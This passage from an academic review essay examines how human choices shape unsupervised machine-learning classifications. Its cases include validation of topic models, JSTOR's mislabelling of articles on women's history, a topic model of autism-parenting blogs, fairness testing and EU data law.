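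*Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) tested topic models on artificial texts generated from ten known topics. A model could repeatedly return similar topics without accurately recovering the original ten. Researchers can't make this check on real texts because they have no true list of topics to compare against.

*Topics, Concepts, and Measurement* (2022) reviewed social science research and found that extensive validation of topic models was increasingly rare, or at least that researchers did not report it systematically. A review by Bernhard-Harrer, Ashour and colleagues, *Beyond standardization* (2025), found no agreed procedure for validation. In *Topic Model Validation Methods and their Impact on Model Selection and Evaluation*, Bernhard and Teuffenbach (2023) found that different validation methods lead researchers to choose different models. Researchers therefore have to defend their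 choice of validation method too.

### What would settle the disagreement

How much unsupervised learning limits the researcher's influence depends largely on whether its groupings reappear under other reasonable choices, and this can vary within a single study. *Organizational Structure and the Research of U.S. Library and Information Science Schools* (2026) identified 15 research themes and then fitted 20 more models, each to half of the publications. Six themes reappeared in at least 90% of these models, but another six reappeared in fewer than half.

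A study's conclusions can also hold when its groupings change. *Modular versus Hierarchical* (2025), a study of mathematical research, tried 72 combinations of settings, which produced groupings that agreed only weakly (average adjusted Rand index 0.34). Its conclusions still held in four complete models with between 1,164 and 2,953 topics. Those four models differed only in minimum topic size, so they were a narrower test than the 72 combinations.

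Suppose somebody reran a large sample of published studies under many defensible choices. If the main conclusions nearly always held, Pääkkönen and Ylikoski's case would be much stronger, because the human choices, though real, would seldom affect what readers learn. If the conclusions often changed, Bechmann and Bowker would have identified a more serious problem than a misleading word. The multiverse analysis by Balluff and colleagues found that some claims failed, but it covered too few studies to estimate a general failure rate.

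The two sides could agree on such a result and still disagree about whether a human choice is a fault. Brigandt, in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About ‘Natural Kinds’*, argues that philosophers have to study any kind together with the human aims that lead people to refer to it. Ludwig (2023) reports that a growing number of philosophers want to discuss scientific classification without natural kinds. On this view, choosing a fine or coarse grouping to suit the question is a necessary part of the analysis.

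I think that is correct, but a choice can still be a fault if the researcher makes it because of the answer it gives. DiMaggio and colleagues fitted five models, with 8 to 12 topics, and chose the one that most clearly showed "government arts support as problematic". They then measured how common that way of presenting the subject was. They reported the choice, and a separate statistical comparison also favoured the 12-topic model. If the rise in 1988–1989 also appears with eight topics, the choice only made the pattern easier to see, but if it appears only with 12, the choice helped to produce the finding.

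Finally, Pääkkönen and Ylikoski's case depends on readers scrutinizing the decisions that researchers disclose. One could test this by giving readers a fully documented topic-model study and a comparable close reading, each containing a questionable decision. If readers caught the problem more often in the topic-model study, that would support their case. If the computation reassured readers and they checked less, disclosure would not be enough. Disclosure also covers only the decisions a researcher knows about, which may not include those she inherited with a standard stop list or an existing model.

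## Discrimination, governance and the article's reception

Bechmann and Bowker claim only "potential" discrimination, which is an important qualification because a decision can change a result without disadvantaging anybody. When the researcher with five social network users switched to logarithms, she moved one person into a different cluster, but nobody was worse off. It would be discrimination only if somebody used the clusters to treat people differently, for example by hiding the posts of "spammers", and this fell more heavily on one group, such as migrants who post a lot to keep in touch with relatives abroad.

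Human choices can also protect a group. A historian who takes "he" and "she" off a standard stop list makes it easier to see how newspapers wrote about women. Finding out whether a project is unfair therefore requires checking its results to see whom the errors affect, rather than counting the human choices involved.

### Women's history under the heading "Men"

Block (2020), in *Erasure, Misrepresentation and Confusion*, did this for JSTOR, a digital library of more than twelve million academic works. JSTOR attaches up to ten topics to each article or chapter to help readers find it. It takes the topics from a fixed list of terms, assembled from 17 existing vocabularies, and applies them using rules written partly by people and partly by software. The topics do not seem to come from a topic model, so this is not a case of unsupervised learning. But a student who sees the topics next to an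 article does not see the list or the rules, just as the reader of a topic-model study may not see the stop list.

Block, a historian of early America, noticed the problem in April 2018 while preparing a talk on women's history. She chose works she knew well, compared JSTOR's topics for them with her own understanding of each work, and did approximate word counts as a check.

One was a widely read article by Jennifer Morgan about how European travellers described African and Native American women. JSTOR listed "Men" as its first topic and did not list "Women" at all, although "women" occurs 169 times in the text and "men" 23 times. The third topic was "African Americans", a term that Block found only once, in the title of a book cited in a footnote. "African" occurs more than 70 times, but neither "Africa" nor "Africans" was a topic.

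She found similar problems in books. Ann Little's biography of Esther Wheelwright mentions the Wabanaki, a Native American people, more than 400 times, but the only ethnic topic JSTOR assigned to any of the book's chapters was "White people". For the chapter about Wheelwright's life in a Wabanaki community, the only topic directly related to Indigenous people was "Wigwams".

Block could not inspect JSTOR's rules, so most of her explanation is inference. Some errors seem to come from confusing different senses of a word. For example, JSTOR gave an article by Linda Kerber the topic "houses", apparently because it often mentions Hull House, a settlement house in Chicago. Block also suspects that JSTOR consulted too few specialists and that its use of Wikipedia brought in that site's weaknesses on race and gender.

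JSTOR's decision to remove "Women" as a topic is better documented. Kerber's article is about the history of women, but its first topic was also "Men". After another historian complained publicly in 2017, "Women" disappeared from the article's topics. A JSTOR employee explained on social media that the company had removed the topic "due to noise", meaning that it produced too many unhelpful matches. "Men" was still the first topic in July 2019. Removing "Women" was much like putting a word on a stop list. Somebody judged, probably for a sound technical reason, that the term carried too little information, and the result was worse for one field of history than for others.

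Block's examples show that JSTOR misrepresented these works. They are weaker evidence that it treated women's history or African American history worse than other subjects, because she did not check a comparable set of articles on a subject such as military history. JSTOR also made many errors unrelated to race or gender, such as giving the topic "Bears" to an article containing the phrase "to bear". She also did not measure how many readers missed an article because of its topics.

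She answers the first point well by noting that errors of the same kind can do different amounts of harm. Anybody can see that an article about bearing arms is not about bears, but a student may well believe that an article wrongly labelled "Men" is about men. In July 2019, the top result for JSTOR's topic "Men" was a study of women's success in economics PhD programmes.

### Speaking for parents

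A topic model can sort texts sensibly and still misrepresent the people who wrote them. In *Speaking on Behalf of*, Baumer and McGee applied LDA to 31,976 posts, about 17 million words in total, from 46 public blogs about raising autistic children.

They made the usual decisions and explain them. They tried between 20 and 75 topics and chose 50, guided partly by a statistical measure of coherence and partly by their own reading. They kept gendered pronouns but removed many personal names, because the first models produced topics made up of names from a single blog and they wanted patterns that ran across several.

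Three of the 50 topics had "vaccine" among their top 20 words. Baumer and McGee read the posts in which each of these topics was most prominent. In one topic, most of the posts falsely claimed that childhood vaccines cause autism. Posts in another covered court cases and quarrels between bloggers. Those in the third were mainly about Andrew Wakefield's retracted 1998 paper and were usually critical of it.

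They say that "anti-vax" would be an accurate label for the first topic, but some of its posts defended vaccination. A journalist who looked only at the label and a list of the blogs that used the topic most could report that a parent opposed vaccination when that parent supported it. The program grouped the posts by vocabulary, and people on both sides of an argument use many of the same words.

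In a milder example, one parent wrote about choosing a separate special-needs school for their own children, without giving anyone else advice. Most other posts in which this topic was prominent argued strongly that separate schools are better for many children. Next to them, the parent's post looks more judgmental than it is.

Baumer and McGee are most concerned about authority. A researcher with such a model can announce what parents of autistic children "really" think, and borrow the parents' credibility on the subject, without asking any of them. Researchers sometimes reread the texts to check an interpretation, but they almost never ask the people who wrote them. The children are even further removed, since the blogs discuss them but rarely quote them. These claims can affect families in practice, because their access to support depends partly on whether officials regard autism as a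 disorder.

Baumer and McGee argue that topic models could cause harm, but they did not find a blogger whom one had hurt. They also distinguish their concern from algorithmic bias, in which a system affects some groups worse than others. Their study therefore supports Bechmann and Bowker's claims about hidden interpretation more than those about discrimination.

It also shows a difficulty with asking researchers to disclose everything. Baumer and McGee did not name the blogs or quote them at length, because a search engine would have identified the writers. As a result, nobody else can repeat the analysis or check their reading of the topics. They suggest involving the bloggers in the interpretation instead, which would at least let the bloggers object.

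### Recording choices and testing results

If Bechmann and Bowker are right about where people make decisions in machine learning, one obvious way to govern AI would be to require developers to record those decisions. In computer vision, Lao has proposed a checklist that would also cover which changes to an image a method treats as harmless, where that assumption is known to fail, and whether anyone tuned an earlier model on the final test data. Lao also wants researchers to try their methods with several pre-trained models, since a method that works with only one may owe its success to that model. The checklist would be a short item in a paper and would not be graded pass or fail.

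In *Pixels and Weights*, Engdahl (2025) describes *Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2021 proposal by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, as the gold standard for documenting datasets. A datasheet covers a dataset's purpose and limitations, among other things.

Engdahl's own research suggests what such a document could miss. For 14 months, he followed a project in which almost a thousand people around the world wore cameras to record their daily lives. The scientists described the activities as captured "in the wild", but they had used an American government survey of domestic life to choose the major types of activity, and they advised participants on how to record them. The survey is easy to mention in a datasheet, but the advice is easier to leave out, because the people who gave it may have thought they were helping rather than deciding what counts as daily life.

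In the JSTOR case, a record that "Women" had been removed and "Men" kept would have let historians object sooner, instead of finding the problem by accident. But a company can document a bad decision thoroughly and still keep it, so regulators would probably also want to see results broken down by group.

Suppose a social network deletes accounts that a clustering program puts in a group labelled "bots", and 500 of 10,000 genuine users lose their accounts by mistake, an overall error rate of 5%. If 9,000 of these users belong to a majority and 360 of them lose their accounts, the majority's error rate is 4%. The other 140 mistakes fall on the remaining 1,000 users, whose error rate is 14%. Nobody would discover this difference from the overall rate, or from even the most careful record of how the program works.

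To calculate the two rates, though, somebody has to decide who belongs to which group. Bowker and Star criticise this kind of classification, and a test can repeat its faults. If the 1,000 users are all classed as "other", their 14% rate could combine a rate of 5% for 900 of them with a rate of 95% for the other 100. The test would then show a moderate problem across the group and miss the severe one affecting those 100 users. Finer categories would help, but each would soon contain too few people to give a reliable rate, and some people would still fit none of them.

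The company also has to get the information, either by asking users, who may refuse, or by guessing from names and photographs. Engdahl cites research by Morgan Scheuerman and colleagues, who found that people building computer vision datasets used visible gender expression as a stand-in for gender identity. A fairness test that relied on this stand-in could misclassify the people it was supposed to protect.

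EU law makes some of this information hard to use. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data about ethnic origin, health, sexual orientation and several other sensitive matters unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Gender is not on that list. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, added an exception for finding and correcting bias in high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and access to public benefits. Developers may use sensitive data for this only if it is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be sufficient. They must also restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

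This exception would not normally cover a library's topic labels or an academic study of blogs. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending it beyond high-risk systems, so anyone planning a test should check the text in force rather than the 2024 version. Both versions permit developers to use the data, but neither specifies which ethnic categories they should test or who should choose them.

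### Can a distorted classification be repaired?

Recording and testing are worthwhile only if people can improve what they find. In her 2021 book *Atlas of AI*, Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects, questions whether they can. Brown (2025) argues in *Ethics and AI Classification* that Crawford never quite decides whether the problem can be solved.

Crawford's main example is ImageNet, a huge collection of pictures that low-paid online workers sorted into categories taken from a database of English words. The categories for people included insults and racial slurs. In 2019, after public criticism, ImageNet's creators asked twelve graduate students to flag offensive or sensitive categories and removed about 56% of the "Person" section. Crawford thought this missed the point, because the collection still had separate categories for "assistant professor" and "associate professor",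 a difference that can't be seen in a person's face.

Brown finds three arguments in her chapter that allow for a solution. The most optimistic is that better-funded and more careful revision would fix the categories. A less optimistic one is that the categories reflect prejudices in language and society, so they will improve only as society does. The last is that sorting things may be fine, but sorting people the same way treats them as objects. If so, developers should avoid classifying people, or at least give them a say in it.

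Brown also finds two arguments that rule out a solution. The first is that every classification is an exercise of power, because whoever draws the boundaries imposes a view of the world. A scheme with ten genders would do this as surely as a scheme with two. The second is that turning people and things into data always removes them from their context and reduces qualities to quantities, and collecting more data can't undo that.

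Brown concludes that Crawford leans towards the view that repair is impossible and puts most weight on the argument from power. He also notices a tension in that argument, because she asks who gets to choose the categories, and this question makes most sense if a different choice could be better.

I think the two pessimistic arguments establish less than they seem to. They may show that no classification is neutral, but one classification can still be fairer than another. A person whose photograph is no longer labelled with a racial slur is better off, whatever is wrong with the rest of ImageNet. Bowker and Star, on whom Crawford draws heavily, also did not go as far as rejecting classification.

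Some categories, however, seem beyond repair. ImageNet had one for "Debtor". Debt is not visible in a photograph, so careful labelling cannot fix the category, and the only sensible correction is to delete it.

JSTOR's attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. In April 2018, "Women" was the ninth topic for Terri Snyder's review of research on early American women. By July, after complaints, it was the first. But the topics "Native Americans" and "African American Literature" had disappeared, although Block considers non-white women central to the review. Judged on gender alone, the change would have looked like a success.

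### How other researchers have used the article

Some of the attention to the article comes from people close to it. It appeared in a special issue of *Big Data & Society* with five other research articles. In *Datafied knowledge production*, the issue's editors, Thylstrup, Flyverbom and Helles (2019), suggest that the tools for producing knowledge from data may be new, but many old concerns about method and what counts as knowledge still apply. This fits Bechmann and Bowker's decision to bring back classification theory. But the editors' view is not an independent assessment, because editors usually think well of what they publish and Thylstrup worked at the same university as Bechmann.

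Bechmann continued with the subject in *Building truths in AI* (2020), written with Henriksen, which reports on fieldwork at a Scandinavian company that makes predictive software for healthcare. The developers had to turn vague and changing patient conditions into one firm "truth" for a model to predict. Henriksen and Bechmann conclude that the developers partly created the truth they set out to find, and warn that healthcare may end up adapting to the algorithms. The paper extends the 2019 article's question from social media to medicine, and from Bechmann and Bowker's own lab to a company that the researchers observed. One difference is that a model that predicts a defined condition already has a human category as its target.

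Outside this circle, the article appears in the bibliography of at least one later book on the sociology of algorithms, though a listing alone does not show that the writer relied on the article's argument.

Several researchers have worked on closely related problems without citing Bechmann and Bowker's article. Brown and Engdahl both draw on Bowker and Star's 1999 book, but Brown does not list the article among his references. Block does not cite it either, although she published a year later on hidden decisions in an automated system. Lao makes nearly the same argument as Bechmann and Bowker without citing them, so the idea seems to have reached computer vision independently of the article.

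Sustained published criticism of the article is also hard to find. This may be because its central claim is modest enough for most readers to accept, or because few of the engineers who might have objected read it. The most relevant objections, such as Pääkkönen and Ylikoski's defence of topic models, come from separate debates.
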